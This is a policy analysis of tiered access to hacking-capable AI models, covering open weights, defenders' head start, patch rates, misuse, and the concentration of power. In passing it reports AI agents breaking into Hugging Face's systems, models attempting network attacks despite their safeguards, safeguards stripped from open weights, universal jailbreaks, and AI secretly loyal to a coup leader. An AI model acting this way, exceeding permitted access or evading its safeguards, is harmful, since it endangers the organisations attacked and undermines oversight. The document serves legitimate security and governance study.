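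### Why open weights are closer to exported software

Published weights, like PGP, cannot be recalled by a later order. Users can also remove the safeguards, much as Fortify switched on the strong encryption in exported copies of Netscape. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that removing them can take minutes.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much capability can spread this way. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of a joint British and American government assessment:

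| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe type of exploit, out of 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the public would have got weaker results from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The model was clearly weaker than the best closed models, but it could sometimes break into a poorly defended network by itself, and Moonshot cannot take that ability back.

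PGP worked on a home computer, but some open-weight models need far more expensive hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The physical concentration Gretzinger points to therefore limits who can train a frontier model and, for now, who can run the largest open ones. It does little to stop smaller models from spreading.

Another difference is that export ciphers put their users at more risk as time passed, while the danger from a particular open-weight model may shrink. The model's abilities stay the same unless someone improves it, and defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. This depends on defenders making those repairs and on people not continuing to add abilities to the model.

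## Whether tiers reduce misuse

The main argument for restricting a model that is good at hacking is that it gives defenders time. They can use the model to find and repair flaws while attackers have only weaker tools, so there is less left to exploit when the attackers catch up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as a "differential access program" of this kind.

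The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast defenders work. Suppose the lead lasts L months and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every h months. The share they have repaired when the lead ends is:

1 − 2^(−L/h)

Suppose defenders have a six-month lead, and let h be the number of months they take to repair half of the remaining flaws. If h is 3, they repair 75% of the flaws in time. If h is 12, they repair only 29%. Halving h raises the share repaired by as much as doubling the lead would.

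The formula omits several factors. Defenders usually fix the worst flaws first, so the percentage repaired understates their progress. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so repairing 75% of them could prevent far fewer than 75% of break-ins. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and stronger models find old ones that earlier models missed.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models limit how long the lead can last, because a developer can't restrict who uses them. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same general score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

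The gap seems longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models on security tasks and simulated attacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with the stronger of the two, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $85 with the closed models it matched.

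Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was good enough at hacking that the company held back the weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lambert considers it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos Preview in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). If so, the first Glasswing partners had a lead of nearly five months. Barry rates GLM-5.3 lower in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If it was six or seven months behind at its August release, it matched models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so the partners' lead may have lasted longer.

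Closed frontier models have also improved. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Each new model therefore gives defenders with privileged access a new head start, but they may still be working through the flaws that the last model found.

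A developer's access tiers do much less to reduce misuse if another company's hosted model is as capable and easier to jailbreak, because attackers can use that model without waiting for open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two rival models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

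### Distillation

Distillation could shorten the lead. Graphistry researchers who tested GLM-5.2 suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. These accusations are not proof, but they are consistent with Anthropic's reports of large-scale attempts to copy its models.

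Tiers may make hacking skills harder to copy than other abilities. When a public model routes security questions to a weaker one, anyone collecting its answers to train another model, a practice called distillation, gets only the weaker model's work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the leading American models at writing exploits. This could also be why open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. But the two gaps come from different tests, and the closed models improved unusually sharply at hacking in April, which would have widened the hacking gap anyway.

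### Whether smaller models could do the same work

A head start is worth little if public models can do everything the restricted one can. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The advantage was much less clear for finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

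AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested small open-weight models on the security flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models recovered much of the same analysis, and argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself.

The main objection is that AISLE made the task too easy. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the small models were told which code to examine and were given hints and a description of the flaw. A reader commenting on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noticed that the models caught the flaw in 18 of 18 cases but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18. At that rate, a search through 1,000 pieces of code with one real flaw would produce about 666 false alarms. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've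 done some things*, describes a similar check on nine flaws that Mythos found. Several models could identify each one if told where to look and what to look for, which is much easier than finding it unaided.

AISLE's results on real software are more persuasive than its replication. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. AISLE may use larger models for this work, and the count covers a different search from Anthropic's. Still, the results show that a defender without Mythos could find flaws in very well-checked code.

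The privileged tier probably had a small lead in finding flaws and a lead of several months in exploiting them. Anthropic later found the same pattern when it compared Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5. Defenders can therefore begin repairs without anyone's approval, as long as the public tier lets them search their own code.

### How fast defenders repair

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 22 May, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

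These counts allow a rough estimate of h. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between the two dates. If all of these were among the 1,499 still open in May, maintainers fixed about 35% of that group in 5.4 months, which makes h about 8.5 months. Some of the patches were surely for flaws reported later, so h could well be longer. It could also be shorter, because Anthropic may not know about every patch, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check may not describe real flaws.

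In May, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. If a patch takes two weeks and most of the flaws are still unpatched after five months, most of the delay comes before anyone starts work on a patch.

After the maintainer publishes a patch, users have to install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. That is close to an h of 3 months, but these are the flaws users should patch first. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) gives figures from the security company Detectify for 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. If new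 flaws arrive at a steady rate, even the lower figure corresponds to an h of about 14 months. More likely, firms repair some flaws quickly and leave others for years.

The table applies the formula to these three estimates. It is an illustration, because each estimate covers a different group of flaws.

| Length of the lead | h = 3 months | h = 8.5 months | h = 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% repaired | 22% | 14% |
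| 5 months | 69% | 33% | 22% |
| 7 months | 80% | 43% | 29% |

With a five-month lead, most open-source flaws would still be there when attackers caught up. The real result is probably worse than the figures in the middle column, because users cannot install a patch until a maintainer has written it.

Published fixes can also help attackers by revealing what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Mozilla had been one of the most productive users of Mythos Preview, so even a capable defender with a head start was exposed to attacks from an open-weight model.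 Mozilla has since repaired a further flaw that the most recent attacks needed.

For flaws Anthropic reports to maintainers from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target for publishing details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but many maintainers would miss these deadlines if they fixed flaws at the pace of 2026.

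### Misuse so far

The best-known case of misuse is still the 2025 espionage campaign, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used ordinary Claude accounts. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first large campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The paper also mentions reports, which it does not present as confirmed, that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to invest more in this area.

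Everyday crime seems to have changed less. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that criminals already use AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks. By mid-September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws, and guessed that attackers did not need them while years-old flaws still worked. A tier that withholds advanced exploit-writing does nothing to stop criminals who rely on phishing and old flaws.

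In July, the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). This is mildly reassuring, though attackers ignore most flaws no matter who finds them. By 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

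A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. At the end of October he still largely held that view but was nervous about it. The timing could mean that attackers had caught up, or, more simply, that defenders with better tools were finding and disclosing more flaws.

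The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The danger may have been exaggerated and the restrictions on Mythos Preview may have achieved little, or the restrictions may have given the most important defenders enough time, and outsiders can't tell which.

Much less is public about misuse of the privileged tiers. In the clearest failure, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, not by passing a vetting process. Both companies' login rules guard against stolen accounts. However, the provider is likely to be the first to notice a stolen account or a dishonest customer, and it has commercial reasons not to disclose either. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that vetting works.

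### The cost of caution

Malicious users are rare, so even a good classifier mostly interrupts legitimate users. Suppose a public model handles 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious, and 5% of all sessions, or 500,000, trigger a fallback. Even if the classifier catches every malicious session, the other 499,000 fallbacks, or 99.8%, affect legitimate users.

The session counts are invented, and 5% is the upper limit Anthropic gave for Fable 5 at launch, but the result does not depend much on these numbers. With ten times as many malicious sessions, at least 98% of fallbacks would still affect legitimate users. If Anthropic cut fallbacks by 60% without missing any malicious users, that share would be 99.5%, although 300,000 fewer people would be interrupted.

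Interrupting 499 legitimate sessions to stop one malicious one is justified if that session would have shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could have got the same help from a free model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report is an example of the latter. A fallback disrupts users much less than a refusal because they still get an answer. Trusted-access programmes reduce the disruption further by exempting the people whom the classifiers would interrupt most often, provided they can get approved.

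This calculation leaves out the harm of excluding defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face did not need a provider's permission to use the model.

### Biology

The head-start argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to every user in a week, but protecting people from a new disease takes vaccines, treatments and ways to detect an outbreak early. A defence against one disease may also not work against the next. If it took five years to halve the population's exposure, a six-month lead would reduce exposure by only about 7%.

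Restricting biological help therefore mostly serves to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading at all, and the restrictions have to last for years. Open-weight models are a more serious problem here than in cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the remaining safeguards. This does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon. AISI also warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, so the four-to-seven-month gap may not apply to biology.

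Some features of virology favour tiering. An attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as advice. Far fewer people routinely need the most sensitive answers in virology than need help with software security, so vetting them is more manageable. The possible harm is also much greater, which makes a wide safety margin easier to justify even if nearly everyone it stops is harmless.

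### What would show that tiering works

Researchers could test whether tiers reduce misuse by waiting until an open-weight model matches a restricted one, then running it in a closed laboratory against two versions of the same software, one from the start of the restricted model's lead and one from the end. If the open-weight model can break into the older version but not the newer one, the repairs made during the lead mattered. This would be better evidence than a fall in cyberattacks, which could have many other causes. Researchers could also compare Glasswing partners with similar organisations that had no access, although the partners' larger security teams would account for some of the difference.

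Anthropic's disclosure ledger could provide more evidence. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a dated digital fingerprint and reveals the details later. Outsiders could then check whether Anthropic already knew about a flaw that attackers exploited, and how long the maintainer had had to fix it. Tiering would look successful if attackers rarely exploited flaws in the ledger before a patch was available. It would look wasteful if they often exploited flaws that had been listed for months. The check depends on Anthropic revealing the details on time, and in June VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline.

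The providers would have to supply the evidence on vetting. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many verified accounts they suspend for misuse, how many of those were stolen, and what the public tier's classifiers blocked that comparable models would have allowed. A low rate of misuse among verified users would be stronger evidence that vetting works if independent testers had tried to get approved under false pretences and failed.

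A few years without a biological attack would prove very little, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI. Controlled studies are more informative. If people using the public tier plan dangerous work no better than people with only a search engine, while people using the unrestricted model do much better, then the safeguards are withholding help that matters. The result would hold only until an open-weight model could give the same help.

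## Who gains power when access is tiered

Restrictions that keep a model from criminals also keep it from competitors, customers and foreign governments. Firms with early access can gain power over their competitors, developers can gain power over their customers, and the country that hosts the models can gain power over other states. A few people inside a company or government could also gain power over everyone else. So far, researchers have measured only what firms with early access gain.

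### Structured access and differential access

The theory behind access tiers predates the current tiers. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. The main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved users could use only over the internet. Structured access needs use controls, which determine who may use the system and for what. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot remove the use controls or build a version without them.

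Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a system does not work. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried it would give offensive answers. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online, after which they could use it however they liked.

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied similar ideas to hacking. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* uses the term "differential access" for giving defenders an advantage over attackers, and describes three approaches:

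- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk abilities, which developers should spread as widely as they can.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk abilities, which developers should distribute under controls, with some defenders first.
- **Deny by Default** suits the riskiest abilities, which only selected defenders should get.

In these terms, Anthropic began with Deny by Default in April 2026 and has since moved towards Manage Access. The 2025 report had suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term. They also acknowledge that managed access delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to verify, and "draws a sharp line between the AI haves and have-nots".

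### Firms with early access and their competitors

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured what early access to Mythos Preview did for 13 American organisations: Glasswing's 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. It compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. Mosk counted the publicly disclosed flaws in each firm's products before and after the launch.

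Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, adding about 36 a month each. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix reported ones. Chinese firms face stricter disclosure rules. A change in the rules around the launch would have distorted the comparison, but Mosk found no sign of one.

This is good evidence that early access helped firms improve their software. Mosk did not measure sales, so it does not show that early access also won them customers. It could have, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had the model from the start and other cybersecurity companies did not.

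Early access also affected independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to software companies and had no access to Mythos Preview. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to remain active. Firms without Mythos therefore got more help from these researchers, which partly made up for their lack of access to the model.

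Jaya Baloo of the security company AISLE argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. AISLE sells a competing approach, but supporters of restrictions share this worry. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems and struggle to hire security staff. Many of them could not make much use of Mythos even if Anthropic gave it to them, so money and staff matter to them at least as much as the access tier.

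### Developers and their customers

A developer that hosts its model can change what customers get after they come to depend on it, as Anthropic did several times with Fable in 2026. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model makes the defensive benefit narrow and dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". The paper argues for verified access of the kind OpenAI offers, which would spread the benefit to more people, though the vendor would still decide who gets access.

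Developers also gain some control over what the public learns about their models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports structured access as a way for academics to study commercial systems, but raises the question of how to stop it from entrenching inequalities between researchers. A company that chooses its testers may choose friendly ones, and the researchers it leaves out cannot check the results.

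*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) defends strict control of the most capable systems. It recommends identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access, so that someone is accountable for every use. These measures make users accountable to the provider without holding it accountable for its own decisions. Shevlane had anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power, and replied that governments could regulate access or developers could hand the decisions to someone else.

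Customers can also switch to open-weight models. According to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, these models now produce most of the tokens generated in everyday business use. If so, developers of closed models have little power over routine work, but much more over customers who need abilities that only the strongest models have, such as advanced exploit-writing.

### The host government and other states

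The US government can influence the companies that own the models. Its sources of influence, according to Chicago Policy Review, include export licences, controls on advanced chips, and Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Other countries also have some bargaining power, but none has everything it would need to replace an American frontier model. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes essential chip-making machines; Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC; and the Gulf states have capital and energy.

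The June export order is the clearest evidence of this power, because it cut off the European Union within days of Anthropic's offer of access. But some of the American advantage did not require a government order. Anthropic itself excluded Chinese and Russian firms, which Mosk compares to an export control. The best models available to Chinese firms were much weaker than Mythos Preview, which the US government's testers scored at 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 for China's GLM-5.2.

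Price can also exclude a country. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the defensive advantage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems. A guarantee against export orders would therefore do little for a poor country whose hospitals could not pay for the model or find people to run it.

Washington weakens this power by using it. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to promote exports of American AI, and the June 2026 order undermined it. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington might switch it off. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who has written about the order, told Axios that the order could be a one-off and that joining the programme still had advantages. Foreign customers have good reason to be more cautious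 than Hoefer, since a single shutdown can stop a product they have spent months building.

The government also gains influence at home. The June executive order in the Federal Register gives officials a say in choosing "trusted partners," which matters because early access helped the Glasswing firms.

### A small group and everyone else

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which treats exclusive access as a danger in itself. Seizing power illegally has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader, openly or in secret, and that a few people might have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and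 strategic planning.

Exclusive access is dangerous because people resisting a coup would have weaker tools than those attempting it. Forethought's researchers expect this gap to grow if AI takes over AI research, since the leading developer could then pull far ahead of its rivals. A chief executive or an official could also cite security to restrict the best model to a few people. Developers already justify access tiers this way, usually sincerely, and outsiders would struggle to tell when security was a pretext.

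*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Project Glasswing. The post argues that Mythos could let a smaller and less expert group attack important digital infrastructure, and that some of the partners run that infrastructure. British government tests provide some evidence for the first claim. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. OpenAI's newer models do considerably better. But someone who can disable a country's networks does not thereby control its army or its courts, and no frontier model is publicly known to have played a part in a coup.

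Glasswing also made access less exclusive. Before the partners received Mythos Preview, only Anthropic's staff had it. Afterwards, a dozen organisations with separate leaders, including some of Anthropic's competitors, could see what it did. They were a limited check on Anthropic, because all of them were American and Anthropic could cut any of them off. Exclusive access is a greater concern in the weeks or months when only a developer's staff can use a model, especially if the public does not know the model exists.

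### Who learns of unpatched flaws first

A company that uses a restricted model to search software for flaws also learns of them before anyone else. The software's owner learns next. SecPod's *What happens after Mythos finds a vulnerability* notes that businesses using the software may still be unaware at that point.

This order makes sense because announcing a flaw before a repair exists would help attackers, but it favours whoever ran the search. A bank that finds a flaw in an open-source program can protect its own copy immediately, while other banks using the same program have to wait.

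Governments want this information too. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Researchers in China may not publish the details before a fix is available, or share them with any foreign organisation except the software's maker. The Chinese state therefore learns of many flaws before the public does.

The United States chose a voluntary system. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) manage it. Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle is supposed to remove duplicates, confirm which reports are real, and send the results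 to the software's makers and users. Officials also planned to search for flaws with closed models such as Mythos, according to The Record, so the government may discover some flaws before anyone else.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised officials advance access to its threat-intelligence reports. Such reports normally describe what attackers are doing, so the promise does not cover every flaw Mythos finds.

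Gold Eagle probably receives only a small fraction of all flaws. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that nobody would see it as the first place to report one. Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosure, warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also said attackers would rather break into one database of unpatched flaws than into a thousand separate projects. A voluntary clearinghouse therefore gives the government less early knowledge than China's law does, but the flaws it collects could still do a lot of damage if stolen.

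### Limits on offensive use

The NSA helps defend American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Under the June executive order, the Treasury had to consult the Department of War, through the NSA's director, when setting up the clearinghouse. The order gives the clearinghouse only defensive tasks, but it does not forbid agencies from exploiting a reported flaw before the software's owner fixes it.

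The main safeguard is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own operations. It is executive policy, so a president can change it. Its 2017 charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners, and a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer might qualify. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process has to change because AI is about to produce a large number of new flaws.

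Intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in these flaws. They are known to stockpile exploits, as Defense One (2026) noted when Glasswing began. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* repeats a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, possibly for attacks on foreign networks. The report relies on anonymous sources, and The Next Web got it from another publication, so it is weak evidence of what the agency does with the model.

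The law constrains private companies more firmly, because breaking into someone else's computer is a crime. The executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to do it.

There is no public sign that Glasswing's early knowledge has led to more attacks. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws in the partners' products did not change, even though the partners disclosed many more flaws. The share exploited within a month of disclosure, initially 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. That drop need not mean that any attacks were prevented, because the share falls by more than half whenever disclosures more than double and the number exploited stays the same. Mosk also relied on catalogues of publicly known attacks, which would miss a successful secret operation by an intelligence agency.

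### Whether open release would spread power

Shevlane doubts that publishing a model's weights would make power more equal. Open release gives each user the freedom to use the technology, but no say over how anyone else uses it. Shevlane also compares AI to handcuffs. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still make most arrests, because they have the legal authority. Similarly, employers can use AI to monitor their workers, who cannot do the same to them.

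Supporters of open release can reply that hacking tools are different. A program that finds flaws works for a charity as well as for the police, and nobody needs legal authority to check their own software. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to defend itself in July. Neither a provider nor a foreign government can withdraw weights that someone has already downloaded.

Criminals can also use an openly released model, and rich organisations can use it on a larger scale. An intelligence agency can run thousands of copies of a very large open-weight model, while a charity may not be able to afford the hardware for one. Open release would therefore reduce the developer's power more reliably than the power of wealthy states and companies.

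These arguments against open release do not justify keeping a model entirely inside the company that built it. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, its staff would still have had the model, but Mozilla would not have had the repairs. Developers can answer that they need time to test a model, and that every additional partner makes a leak more likely. Unauthorised users did reach Mythos Preview through a supplier. These concerns support a short period of internal use, during which outside evaluators could at least find out what the model can do and who is using it.

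For models that are very good at hacking, hosted access for several independent organisations seems better than either releasing the model publicly or restricting it to the developer. It keeps some control over misuse while letting people outside the developer check its claims and defend themselves. It works less well if all the organisations depend on one developer, or if one government chooses them.

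### What the remedies would change

| Remedy | Whose power it would mainly limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Developers and favoured firms | Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs, but the US government's threshold is classified |
| Appeals | Developers | Applicants can try Anthropic again after seven days, but no outside appeal is publicly known |
| Independent vetting | Developers | No independent body decides who gets access |
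| Guaranteed access for allies | The host government | Proposed |
| Funds for small defenders | Favoured firms | A few programmes exist |
| Disclosure of internal models | Small groups inside developers | No general federal requirement |
| Statutory rules | Developers, and the government if the rules bind it too | Three major proposals in Congress, none of them law |

Published criteria help a company that meets them but lacks connections. They do little for a small charity that cannot meet them. An applicant who thinks the developer applied them unfairly also needs an outside review of the decision. Shevlane suggested a central body that would host many developers' models and decide on access by common standards. It would not share a developer's commercial interest in the decision, but it would hold a great deal of power, so it would need an appeals process too. The US government already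 helps to review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access, which provides some outside vetting but adds to that government's influence.

Chicago Policy Review proposes a framework for allies that would specify what determines their level of access, when Washington may restrict it, and what protects them from a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else could use the models. A European hospital or bank could plan more easily under such a framework, but it would be much less useful if a president could suspend it by private letter, as happened with Fable 5.

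Funding for small defenders would most help organisations that could not use a frontier model on their own. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools suited to hospitals and utilities, and to send engineers to install them. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. The executive order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program in August.

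None of this would reveal what a developer's staff can do with an unreleased model. Developers could disclose each such model's dangerous abilities, how many people can use it without safeguards, and who checks their activity, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Disclosure matters most when a group plans to misuse a model, but such a group would not volunteer this information.

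A law could require disclosure, but the proposals in Congress would shift power in different ways. The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see models before release, while the MONITOR Act would let officials stop a release. Both would reduce developers' freedom to decide alone but give more power to the government that hosts the models. Published standards and court review would limit how officials could use that power.
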